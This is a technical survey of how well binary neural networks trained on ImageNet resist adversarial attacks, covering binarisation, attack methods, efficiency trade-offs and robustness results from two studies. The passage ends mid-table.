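# How well binary neural networks trained on ImageNet resist adversarial attacks

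## Binary networks, adversarial attacks and how robustness is measured

In most layers of a binary neural network, the weights, and usually the activations, take only the values +1 and −1. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network processes an input. An ordinary, full-precision network stores both as 32-bit floating-point numbers. A binary weight takes up one bit, and bitwise operations can replace most of the multiplications, so engineers use binary networks to run image classifiers on phones, cameras and other small, low-power devices.

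Changing the pixels of a photograph very slightly, in a carefully chosen direction, can often change the class that an image classifier predicts, even though a person sees no difference. It isn't obvious whether binary networks should resist such changes better or worse than other networks. Rounding every intermediate value to +1 or −1 could erase small changes. It could also just make the network awkward to attack with tools built for smooth functions, which is a much weaker kind of safety. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, ran the first formal tests, on small images of digits and objects. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the direct evidence comes mainly from two groups. Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021), in *BreakingBED*, compared binary networks with full-precision ones and with networks shrunk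 in other ways. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, tested seven binarisation methods against ten attacks.

### What a binary layer computes

A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the products. In the convolutional layers that do most of the work in these classifiers, a small filter of weights slides across the image and produces one such sum at each position. Zhao and colleagues write the binary version as

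$$o = (\operatorname{sign}(a) \circledast \operatorname{sign}(w)) \odot \alpha$$

where $a$ stands for the incoming activations, $w$ for the weights and $o$ for the output. The sign function returns +1 for zero and for any positive number, and −1 for any negative one. The symbol $\circledast$ is a convolution in bitwise arithmetic, and $\odot$ multiplies the result element by element by $\alpha$, the scaling factor. This is an optional real number that brings the output closer to what the full-precision layer would have produced.

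Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, derived a value for it. They looked for the binary filter $B$ and the positive number $\alpha$ that make $\alpha B$ the best stand-in for a real filter $W$ with $n$ entries, in the sense of minimising $\|W - \alpha B\|^2$. Since every entry of $B$ is +1 or −1, $B^\top B$ is always $n$, and the expression expands to $\alpha^2 n - 2\alpha W^\top B + W^\top W$. Whatever $\alpha$ is, this is smallest when each entry of $B$ has the sign of the matching entry of $W$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero then gives

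$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |W_i|,$$

the average size of the weights. Other methods learn the factor during training. Galloway and colleagues, for instance, inserted a small learned multiplier into the hidden layers.

A small example shows how much precision the rounding loses. For activations (0.7, −0.2, 0.1, −1.3) and weights (0.4, −0.3, −0.6, −0.5), the full-precision sum of products is 0.93. Using only the signs gives 2. Multiplying that by the average size of the weights (0.45) and of the activations (0.575) gives about 0.52. If only the weights are binary, the scaled sum is about 0.95, close to the full-precision value.

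Binarising only the weights is a milder operation than binarising weights and activations together. Rastegari and colleagues built both kinds of network. On ImageNet, their versions of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer classifier, ranked the correct class first for 60.8% of images with binary weights only and 51.2% with both binary, compared with 69.3% at full precision. The two kinds also differ for an attacker. A network with binary weights and real-valued activations is still, as a function of the image, an ordinary network with unusual weights, so it has exact gradients, which are lost when the activations are binary too. The binary networks in both ImageNet studies have binary weights and activations, so findings about weight-only networks don't automatically apply to them.

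"Most layers" in the definition usually excludes the first and the last. Rastegari and colleagues kept these two in full precision because bitwise arithmetic speeds up a layer less when it has few input channels or tiny filters. The first layer has only three input channels (red, green and blue), and the last has 1×1 filters. Galloway and colleagues also kept the first layer in 32-bit numbers. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) uses binary weights in the first layer but gives it 8-bit pixel values as input. In either design, a small change to a pixel reaches the first layer intact. In a plain chain of binary layers with no scaling of the activations, the change then has no further effect unless it flips the sign of some activation.

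### Training through a function with no slope

Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The sign function obstructs this because it is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, which makes any gradient passed back through it zero as well. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, compared several ways round the problem. One, which they called the straight-through estimator, was to copy the gradient from the output of the hard threshold to its input, as if the threshold were not there. Courbariaux and colleagues trace the idea to lectures by Geoffrey Hinton in 2012.

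The version that Courbariaux and colleagues use has one refinement. If $q = \operatorname{sign}(r)$ and $g_q$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $q$, they set

$$g_r = g_q \cdot 1_{|r| \le 1}$$

so the gradient passes unchanged when $r$ lies between −1 and 1, and vanishes otherwise. This amounts to pretending, on the backward pass only, that the sign function is a ramp that rises from −1 to 1 and then goes flat. Without the cut-off, they found, performance is significantly worse. (The name has a second use. As *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out, it can also mean a more principled estimator for neurons that fire at random. The substitution above is the one that matters for image classifiers.)

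Training also needs a real-valued copy of every weight, because gradient steps are too small to change a weight that can only be +1 or −1. The copy adds up these steps, and the binary weight flips when the copy crosses zero. Courbariaux and colleagues clip the copies to the range from −1 to 1, since they would otherwise drift far from zero with no effect on the binary weights. The copies can be discarded after training.

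The sign functions that complicate training also complicate attacks. The strongest attacks follow the gradient of the error with respect to the image, which has to pass back through these functions. To get a usable direction, an attacker has to use a substitute gradient, typically the one from training. A poor substitute can make the attack fail even though adversarial images exist close to the original, which is known as gradient masking.

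### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the evidence on binary classifiers comes from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The 2012 ImageNet challenge set has about 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size, and the usual practice, which Rastegari and colleagues follow, is to shrink each one and feed the network a crop of 224×224 pixels.

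With three colour values per pixel, a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet crop contains 150,528, 49 times as many. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and ImageNet has about 1,280. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so 5% accuracy under attack is worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 but 50 times the guessing rate on ImageNet.

### Adversarial images and their budgets

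Christian Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and the definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by changing a real one in a small, well-crafted way so that the network gives a wrong output. For example, an altered picture of a panda may still look like a panda to a person while the classifier labels it as something else. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Zhao and colleagues use untargeted attacks throughout.

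"Small" needs a measure. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the pixel values. The two usual measures are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that neither is a perfect measure of what people perceive as similar. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

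Budgets are easy to misread because pixel values are given on two scales. Image files store each colour value, called a grey level here, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers divide by 255 and work between 0 and 1.

| ℓ∞ budget, 0–1 scale | In grey levels (0–255) |
|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.77 |
| 0.0039 | 1 |
| 0.0078 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 7.65 |
| 0.063 | 16 |

The commonly used budget of 0.03 is about 8 grey levels, which is hard to see in a photograph. The smaller budget of 0.003 is less than one grey level. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range. A change of 0.003 therefore can't be stored in an 8-bit file, because rounding either removes it or turns it into a whole grey level, which is over the budget. An attack at 0.003 acts on the floating-point numbers that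 enter the network. It is useful for comparing fragile networks, but the result can't be saved as an image in the usual format. Full-precision networks can also fail from changes almost as small. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

Both ImageNet studies report their attack budgets unclearly. Zhao and colleagues give the ℓ∞ budget for their white-box ImageNet results as 0.003 in the text and 0.03 in a table caption. The text must be right, because they also report there that the binary networks fall to zero accuracy at 0.03, and the accuracies in the table are well above zero. Vemparala and colleagues state no scale. Their budgets of 2 to 16 for one attack make sense only in grey levels, but on that scale their budgets of 0.1 and 0.5 for another would be fractions of a single level, so comparing those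 figures with other studies' is risky.

An ℓ2 budget can also mislead, because the same budget allows a smaller change per value in a larger image. Zhao and colleagues use 0.5 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Spread evenly, that allows a change of about 2.3 grey levels to each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but only about a third of a level to each of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet crop.

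### White-box attacks

A threat model sets out what the attacker knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients. The attacker's task is to find the $\delta$ within the budget that maximises the loss $L$, the measure of error that the network was trained to reduce.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

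$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The method moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, whichever direction increases the loss, then clips any value that leaves the valid range. This crude step works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. With $n = 150{,}528$, $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.003$, the sum shifts by about 4.5, although each input moves by less than one grey level.

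Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $S$ the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ a projection that returns the image to the nearest permitted point whenever a step overshoots. For the ℓ∞ norm that just means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks were full-precision ones, with gradients that describe the loss accurately.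 For binary activations the gradient is a stand-in, and the conjecture loses much of its footing.

Two further attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network and set no budget in advance. Carlini and Wagner minimise $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is positive until the network's raw score for the wrong class overtakes all the others, and zero from then on. They run thousands of gradient steps and search for the value of $c$ that yields the closest adversarial image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as linear around the current image, which makes the boundaries between classes flat, and move straight to the nearest boundary. The real boundaries curve, so the algorithm repeats the step from each new point until the label changes. On CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the ℓ2 norm of the DeepFool change averaged 0.27%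 of the image's, compared with 3.5% for FGSM. To compare such attacks with the others, Zhao and colleagues impose a budget on the images the attacks produce.

### Black-box attacks

A black-box attacker has no access to the network's weights or gradients. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the network and uses its outputs to guide the attack.

Score-based attacks use the network's scores for each class. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, applied one such attack, SPSA, to image classifiers. SPSA picks a random direction in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount. It queries the network a short step along that direction and a short step the opposite way, estimates the slope from the difference, and averages many such estimates to approximate the gradient. NATTACK learns a bell-shaped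 distribution of images around the original, from which a random draw is likely to be adversarial. Square randomly searches for changes to square patches of the image and needs fewer queries. None of the three depends on the straight-through estimator, so they are a useful check on gradient attacks against binary networks.

Decision-based attacks use only the network's predicted label. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes random steps along the border between classes, moving closer to the original image. The Evolutionary attack has the same goal but uses an evolution strategy, which needs fewer queries because it adapts its random steps to those that worked before.

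GenAttack, the only black-box attack that Vemparala and colleagues ran on ImageNet, uses a genetic algorithm to create adversarial images. It starts with a small set of copies of the original image, each with different random noise, and scores them by how close they come to fooling the network. It then keeps and combines the best ones, adds random mutations, and repeats the process for hundreds of generations.

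A transfer attack may need no queries to the target. The attacker crafts the altered image on a different network, the surrogate, and shows it to the target. This works because networks tend to make the same mistakes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with different layers or different training images. An attacker who can query the target can also train the surrogate on its outputs. According to Galloway and colleagues, Nicolas Papernot's group compromised classifiers 80% of the time in this way on small datasets. Zhao and colleagues use SI-NI-FGSM, an iterated form of FGSM that adds momentum to its steps and averages gradients over rescaled copies of the image, so that the altered image is less specific to the surrogate.

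AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines several of these ideas in a standard test. It runs a minimum-distance attack, Square and two self-tuning versions of PGD, and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Neither ImageNet study used it.

### Accuracy under attack

Measuring accuracy under attack can overestimate a network's robustness but never underestimate it. Any adversarial image the attack finds is a real failure, but a weak attack can miss others that exist. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy against a better attacker, and a high figure is little evidence of robustness if the attack was weak.

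Adversarial accuracy can also be reported in absolute or normalised form. Absolute adversarial accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Normalised adversarial accuracy is that share divided by the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered images. The two measures can rank a pair of networks in opposite order. For example, if a full-precision network's accuracy falls from 70% to 21% under attack and a binary network's falls from 50% to 20%, the full-precision network is slightly ahead in absolute accuracy. But the binary network looks clearly more robust in normalised accuracy, with 40% against 30%.

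Zhao and colleagues report normalised accuracy to compare networks with different clean accuracies. Vemparala and colleagues define strain as the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes, which equals one minus normalised accuracy. Their ImageNet tables give absolute accuracies.

Normalising separates the damage done by the attack from mistakes the network would have made anyway, but it can make a weak classifier look better than it is. If a network gets only the easy images right, an attack will usually overturn a smaller share of its correct answers, because easy images tend to lie far from any class boundary. For example, a program that labels every image "goldfish" has a clean accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet and a normalised adversarial accuracy of 100%. The absolute figure is more useful to someone who relies on the device in the field, because it measures how many answers are right.

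Normalising by clean accuracy hardly affects the comparison on CIFAR-10, where Zhao and colleagues report clean accuracies of 93.67% for the full-precision ResNet-18 and between 90.31% and 91.73% for the binary versions. It matters more on ImageNet, where the full-precision network has a clean accuracy of 69.29% and the binary ones between 54.38% and 60.14%. If the full-precision network and the least accurate binary one classified the same number of attacked ImageNet images correctly, the binary network's normalised score would be 27% higher.

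## What binarisation saves on edge devices and what it costs in accuracy

Binary networks are smaller and faster than full-precision networks, but less accurate on ordinary images. Published speedups range from 58 times down to about 5, depending largely on whether the researchers timed one layer or a whole network. The savings matter most on edge devices, which run the network themselves instead of sending images to a server.

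### Counting matches instead of multiplying

Take eight binary activations and eight binary weights:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Weight | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Product | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| XNOR of the bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to 2. A processor can get this answer without multiplying anything. It stores +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0, then applies XNOR, a logical operation that returns 1 when two bits are equal and 0 when they differ. Since the product of two signs is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't, XNOR carries the same information as the product. Here it finds five matches and three mismatches, and 5 − 3 = 2. With $p$ matches in a list of length $n$, the sum is

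$$p - (n - p) = 2p - n,$$

which is how Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BHViT*, write the rule.

Binary networks are fast because a 64-bit processor can compare 64 pairs of signs in one step and count the matches with a built-in instruction. A 3×3 filter that spans 256 channels has 2,304 weights, which fit into 36 words of 64 bits.

Binarisation gives its full speed-up only when both the weights and the activations are binary. If only the weights are, each multiplication becomes an addition or a subtraction, which Rastegari and colleagues estimate makes the network about twice as fast. They note that there is no speed-up on processors that already multiply and add in a single step. Networks with only binary weights still save as much storage as fully binary ones.

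A binary layer can sometimes pass the result of a count straight to the next layer as a bit. *Larq Compute Engine* (Bannink, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2020) describes free software that runs binary networks on phones and similar devices. Its converter calculates a threshold for each channel in advance, so the device only has to check which side of the threshold the count falls on. This doesn't work when the network also needs the real-valued result, as most newer binary networks do, because their full-precision shortcuts carry real numbers past the binary layers. Bannink and colleagues found that these shortcuts add little running time and improve accuracy a great deal. The shortcuts also let a small change in the image bypass the sign functions.

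### What one layer saves

The best-known claims for binary networks, 32 times less storage and 58 times less computation, come from Rastegari and colleagues. The first is simply one bit in place of 32. The second is easy to misread. The abstract presents 58 as a ratio of operation counts, but the experiments section shows that it is a measured time, for one convolution on a CPU, leaving out memory allocation and memory access. The operation count gives a slightly higher figure, from the formula

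$$S = \frac{64\,cN_W}{cN_W + 64}$$

where $c$ is the number of input channels and $N_W$ the number of positions in the filter. With 256 channels and a 3×3 filter, $S$ is 62.27.

The 64 in the formula is the number of binary operations the CPU performs per clock cycle, and the formula assumes only one full-precision operation in the same time. Modern chips can perform several. Bannink and colleagues estimate that the Cortex-A76, a processor core for phones, can perform 8 floating-point multiply-and-add steps per cycle, 32 in 8-bit arithmetic and 78 in binary. The chip has special instructions for the first two, whereas binary arithmetic needs separate instructions to compare, count and add. On arithmetic alone, binary is about 10 times faster than floating point but only 2.4 times faster than 8-bit. Bannink and colleagues also criticise the 58-fold figure because it was reported without absolute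 times or information on how well the full-precision baseline had been optimised.

On a Pixel 1 phone, Bannink and colleagues found that binary convolutions ran 8.5 to 18.5 times faster than floating-point ones, with an average of 15 times. They ran 10.8 times faster than 8-bit convolutions on average. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small hobbyist computer, the average speedups were 17.5 times over floating point and 8.3 times over 8-bit. These gains exceed what the arithmetic predicts, which Bannink and colleagues attribute to memory. The weights of a 3×3 layer with 256 input and 256 output channels take up 72 KiB in binary form, small enough to stay in the processor's fast cache, and 32 times as much in floating point. The Pixel 1 dates from 2016 and its processor is older than the Cortex-A76, so the lead over 8-bit arithmetic could be a good deal smaller on newer phones.

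### What a whole network saves

Vemparala and colleagues, who work at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, give figures for a complete ResNet-18. Binarising it by the XNOR-Net method cut its memory from 46.72 to 4.14 MB, about 11 times, and its ImageNet accuracy from 69.0% to 49.1%. The sizes of the network's layers explain why the saving is 11 times and not 32:

| Part of ResNet-18 | Weights | Full precision (MB) | Binary network (MB) |
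|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 9,408 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3×3 convolutions (binary) | 10,985,472 | 43.94 | 1.37 |
| 1×1 convolutions in the shortcuts | 172,032 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Final layer | 512,000 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Total | 11,678,912 | 46.72 | 4.15 |

Only the 3×3 convolutions shrink. The remaining layers hold about 6% of the weights, but at 32 bits each these take up two-thirds of the binary network's memory. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the weights stays at 32 bits, the network shrinks by a factor of

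$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/32}.$$

Leaving even 1% of the weights at full precision brings the factor down from 32 to about 24.

Computation follows the same pattern. By Vemparala and colleagues' measure, it fell from 1,814 million to 173 million operations, a factor of about 10. Their measure is based on a block on a Xilinx chip that can perform 48 XNOR operations at once, and the totals are consistent with counting 48 of these as one multiplication. On that count, the first layer accounts for 118 million of the 173 million operations because it applies its very few weights all over a large image.

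Vemparala and colleagues also tried ABC-Net, which approximates each real-valued convolution by a weighted sum of several binary ones. With three binary versions of the weights and three of the activations, accuracy rose to 59.8%. Memory also rose, to 6.28 MB, and computation to 417 million operations, so the network still needed about a quarter of the original's computation.

The measured speedups for whole networks are smaller still. *BiBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight binarisation methods and timed them on ARM processors, the kind found in phones and small computers. Most of the methods ran 5.45 times faster than full precision on average, although binarisation reduced computation about 12 times in theory. The gain was larger on weaker chips, probably because powerful ones speed up floating-point networks by splitting the work between several cores.

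Part of the lost time goes on operations that stay in full precision. Bannink and colleagues profiled QuickNet, a binary network they designed for speed, on the Raspberry Pi. Binary multiplication and addition took 53% of the running time, and full-precision operations took 39%. In *A&B BNN*, Ma, Qiao and colleagues (2024) counted the multiplications reintroduced by features that improve accuracy, such as scaling factors, normalisation and real-valued shortcuts. They reported 3.2 million per image in the XNOR-Net version of ResNet-18 and 22.4 million in ReActNet-18, a more accurate successor. These counts can't include the first layer, which alone takes 118 million in a standard ResNet-18. Ma and colleagues removed the multiplications or replaced them with bit shifts, which multiply by powers of two. Their version of ReActNet-18 scored 61.4% on ImageNet, against 65.5% for the original.

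The evidence is weakest on energy use, although the case for binary networks on battery-powered devices depends on it. Neither Bannink and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues measured it, and none of their devices is a microcontroller, the smallest class of edge hardware. The low energy figures come from specialised chips. Conti, Schiavone and Benini reported 21.6 femtojoules per operation for their XNOR Neural Engine in 2018. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BWTA*, credit FINN, Xilinx's system for running binary networks on reprogrammable chips, with far lower power use and very short delays. Energy per operation is a poor guide to energy per image, because the unbinarised layers and the memory traffic also draw power.

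### Clean accuracy today

The 49.1% in the BMW and Munich study is low for a binary network, even among those of 2021. Better training methods and changes to the architecture have recovered much of the loss:

| Network | Full precision | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, XNOR-Net | 69.3% | 51.2% |
| ResNet-18, ReActNet | 69.6% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-18, BNext | 69.7% | 68.4% |
| DeiT-Small (transformer), ReActNet's method | 79.9% | 49.5% |
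| BHViT-Small (part transformer) | 79.3% | 70.1% |

The BNext row comes from *Join the High Accuracy Club on ImageNet with A Binary Neural Network* (2022). Its largest network reached 80.57%, well above a full-precision ResNet-18, but this required a much larger binary network. Progress at a fixed size has become slow. *SURGE* (2026), which adapts the substitute gradient during training, beat the earlier method RBONN on ResNet-18 by 0.6 points with one-stage training and 0.2 with two-stage training.

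Small, efficient architectures are harder to binarise because they have little redundancy to lose. Many of them rely on depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter processes only one channel and so adds up very few products. In *BD-Net*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first successful binarisation of these layers, in MobileNet V1. They needed what they call a 1.58-bit convolution, which is not strictly binary.

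Binarisation lowers accuracy more in transformers than in convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weight how much each patch draws on every other. Binary attention can only switch a connection on or off, so it can't give a closely related patch more weight than a loosely related one. Qin and colleagues add that attention multiplies activations by other activations, which training can't adjust directly as it can the weights. Gao and colleagues list binary versions of DeiT-Small, a standard transformer, that score between 17.4% and 55.7%. Their own BHViT-Small reaches 70.1%, partly because it uses convolutions in its early stages, but it keeps some layers at full precision and scores 68.4% when those layers are binary.

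The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Across the eight methods that Qin and colleagues tested, binary networks kept 95% to 97% of full-precision accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 75% to 79% on ImageNet. The binary ImageNet networks in the attack studies have clean accuracies between 49% and 60%, well below the best available, and more accurate binary networks might respond differently to attacks.

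### Why most devices use 8-bit networks

In 2020 Bannink and colleagues wrote that floating-point and 8-bit networks still dominated in real products because binary networks were hard to train and lacked software and hardware support. All three problems remain. Qin and colleagues found that one of their more accurate methods took almost five times as long to train as a full-precision network. They also found only two libraries that could put binary networks on ARM devices, and neither could run XNOR-Net as published, because it rescales the activations for every image. This last obstacle is minor, since Rastegari and colleagues had found that dropping the rescaling reduced accuracy by less than one point on AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier.

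Hardware is the bigger problem. An 8-bit ResNet loses almost no accuracy, and chip makers have built their products around 8-bit arithmetic. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, name three accelerators for small devices, including Google's Coral Edge TPU, that run only quantised networks, which use low-precision numbers. According to Ding and colleagues, most software for graphics processors supports only 4-bit and 8-bit integers for low-precision calculations. Researchers still design chips for binary networks, such as the accelerator in *PiC-BNN* (2026), which computes inside its memory. None of these works counts devices in use, but they all suggest that binary networks remain niche compared with 8-bit ones.

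### When the attacker holds the device

A company that runs its classifier on a server can keep the weights to itself. On an edge device the weights have to be somewhere in the product, and anyone can buy the product, take it apart and try to read its memory. Encryption and locked chips make this harder, but the attacker has unlimited time and needs to succeed only once, because every unit with the same software contains the same network. With the weights in hand, the attacker can run white-box attacks on an ordinary computer. (Someone who can also write to the memory could change the weights themselves, which is a different kind of attack.)

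Vemparala and colleagues, however, consider white-box attacks less practical in most real settings, because outsiders can't easily access a model's internals. That argument is strong for a model on a server but weaker for one in a doorbell camera, although it is an open question how often attackers manage to extract the weights from such products.

An attacker who can't read the memory can try to copy the network's behaviour instead. Huckelberry and colleagues tested this on 8-bit networks, assuming the attacker had temporary physical access to the device and could bypass the camera, feed images straight into the electronics and read the predicted label from an output pin. They sent 50,000 images to a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained their own network on the labels it returned. The copy agreed with the original on about 83% of images. They then ran PGD on the copy with a budget of 8 grey levels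 and fed the altered images to the original, whose accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%. They estimated that collecting the labels would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the microcontroller. The accuracy of a network that detects people in images fell less, from 86.1% to 73.4% under FGSM, the more damaging of the two attacks in that case.

This is technically a transfer attack, since the gradients come from the copy. It avoids the problem of rounded activations because the copy is a full-precision network with exact gradients. The experiment gave the attacker an advantage by using 50,000 images from the target's training data. Huckelberry and colleagues tested no binary networks and nothing on the scale of ImageNet, where the same number of queries per class would total five million.

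## Gradient attacks on binary networks trained on ImageNet

Binary networks trained on ImageNet resist some gradient attacks much better than full-precision networks, but only when the changes to the image are tiny. A multi-step attack that makes changes of a more usual size reduces the accuracy of both kinds to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues found that binary networks did better against every gradient attack they tried. Vemparala and colleagues found that they did better against PGD but not against the simpler FGSM.

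### Seven binary versions of ResNet-18

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 eight times, once at full precision and once with each of seven binarisation methods:

- the original 2016 method of Courbariaux and colleagues, which takes plain signs;
- XNOR-Net and DoReFa-Net (both 2016), which calculate scaling factors from the weights;
- Bi-Real Net (2018), which uses a closer approximation to the slope of the sign function in training;
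- XNOR-Net++ (2019), which learns separate scaling factors for the channels, rows and columns of a layer's output;
- ReActNet (2020), which learns the threshold at which an activation switches from −1 to +1;
- ReCU (2021), which standardises the weights and pulls in the extreme ones before taking their signs.

All eight networks were trained for 120 epochs with the same settings. This makes the comparison fair, but it may keep some methods from reaching their best accuracy. ReActNet scores 60.1% on clean images here, while its best published ResNet-18 version reaches 65.5%.

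Zhao and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen images. The attack columns below show normalised accuracy, with a perturbation budget of 0.003 for the ℓ∞ attacks and 0.5 for the ℓ2 attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM (ℓ∞) | PGD (ℓ∞) | DeepFool (ℓ∞) | PGD (ℓ2) | Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 69.29% | 13.96% | 2.46% | 21.87% | 6.19% | 26.62% |
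| 2016 method | 54.38% | 47.66% | 26.33% | 60.00% | 50.47% | 68.22% |
| XNOR-Net | 56.52% | 35.65% | 13.08% | 58.24% | 28.15% | 51.65% |
| DoReFa-Net | 57.19% | 30.54% | 10.59% | 49.73% | 24.82% | 55.26% |
| Bi-Real Net | 58.21% | 29.05% | 5.80% | 46.03% | 16.90% | 54.85% |
| XNOR-Net++ | 54.63% | 22.01% | 5.72% | 44.32% | 16.60% | 50.28% |
| ReActNet | 60.14% | 23.41% | 5.82% | 49.41% | 16.92% | 39.87% |
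| ReCU | 54.96% | 32.71% | 9.33% | 52.13% | 24.72% | 40.82% |

Every binary network scores higher than the full-precision one under every attack. The 2016 method scores highest under all of them, which is odd, since it is the simplest of the seven and has the lowest clean accuracy. Its lack of scaling factors doesn't explain the result, because ReCU also has none in the formula Zhao and colleagues give, yet it does worse under PGD than XNOR-Net and DoReFa-Net, which have them. Low clean accuracy doesn't explain it either, because XNOR-Net++ is almost as inaccurate on clean images and has the lowest score of any binary network under PGD.

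The methods also use different substitute gradients, which the attacker needs too. Zhao and colleagues don't say which substitutes their attacks used, but the obvious choice is the one each network was trained with. If so, a network could score well simply because its substitute works poorly for attacks, which would be gradient masking.

Zhao and colleagues also average the five attack columns into a "robustness score", which is 14.2% for the full-precision network and between 27.1% and 50.5% for the binary ones. This average isn't a very good measure of security, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. The lowest figure for each network is a better measure, and for all eight networks it comes from PGD under the ℓ∞ norm.

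Two of the other attacks were probably not at full strength. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the nearest adversarial image, so if it runs for long enough it should succeed almost everywhere PGD does with the same norm and budget. But the full-precision network kept 26.6% of its correct answers under Carlini–Wagner and only 6.2% under PGD, and Carlini–Wagner was also weaker than PGD on all seven binary networks. DeepFool, which also looks for a minimal change, did worse than single-step FGSM on all eight networks. The cause may be that Zhao and colleagues imposed a budget on these two attacks after running them. If DeepFool has pushed an image just across a class boundary, trimming the change to fit the budget can move the image back to the correct side.

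### Why the budget must be 0.003

The white-box attacks in Zhao and colleagues' table can't have used the budget of 0.03 given in its caption, because at 0.03 the binary networks classify no images correctly. The black-box attacks in the same table did use 0.03, and the most likely explanation is that they wrote one number for both.

A reader who trusts the mistaken caption would conclude that binary networks withstand changes of nearly 8 grey levels, when they only sometimes withstand changes of about three-quarters of one level. At a budget of 0.03, the full-precision network's accuracy must also be zero, because Zhao and colleagues report that it does worse than the binary networks at every budget. The binary networks' advantage therefore ends at some budget below 0.03.

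An attacker who has to save the altered image in an 8-bit file needs a budget of at least one grey level, about a third more than 0.003. Zhao and colleagues give exact figures only for 0.003, but all the networks would do somewhat worse against an attacker with a budget of one grey level.

### How many answers remain right

Multiplying the normalised figures by clean accuracy shows whether the binary lead survives in absolute terms. For the 2016 method under PGD, absolute accuracy is

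$$0.2633 \times 54.38\% \approx 14.3\%,$$

and for the full-precision network it is 0.0246 × 69.29%, or about 1.7%. The same calculation for the other networks gives:

| Network | FGSM (ℓ∞) | PGD (ℓ∞) | PGD (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 9.7% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
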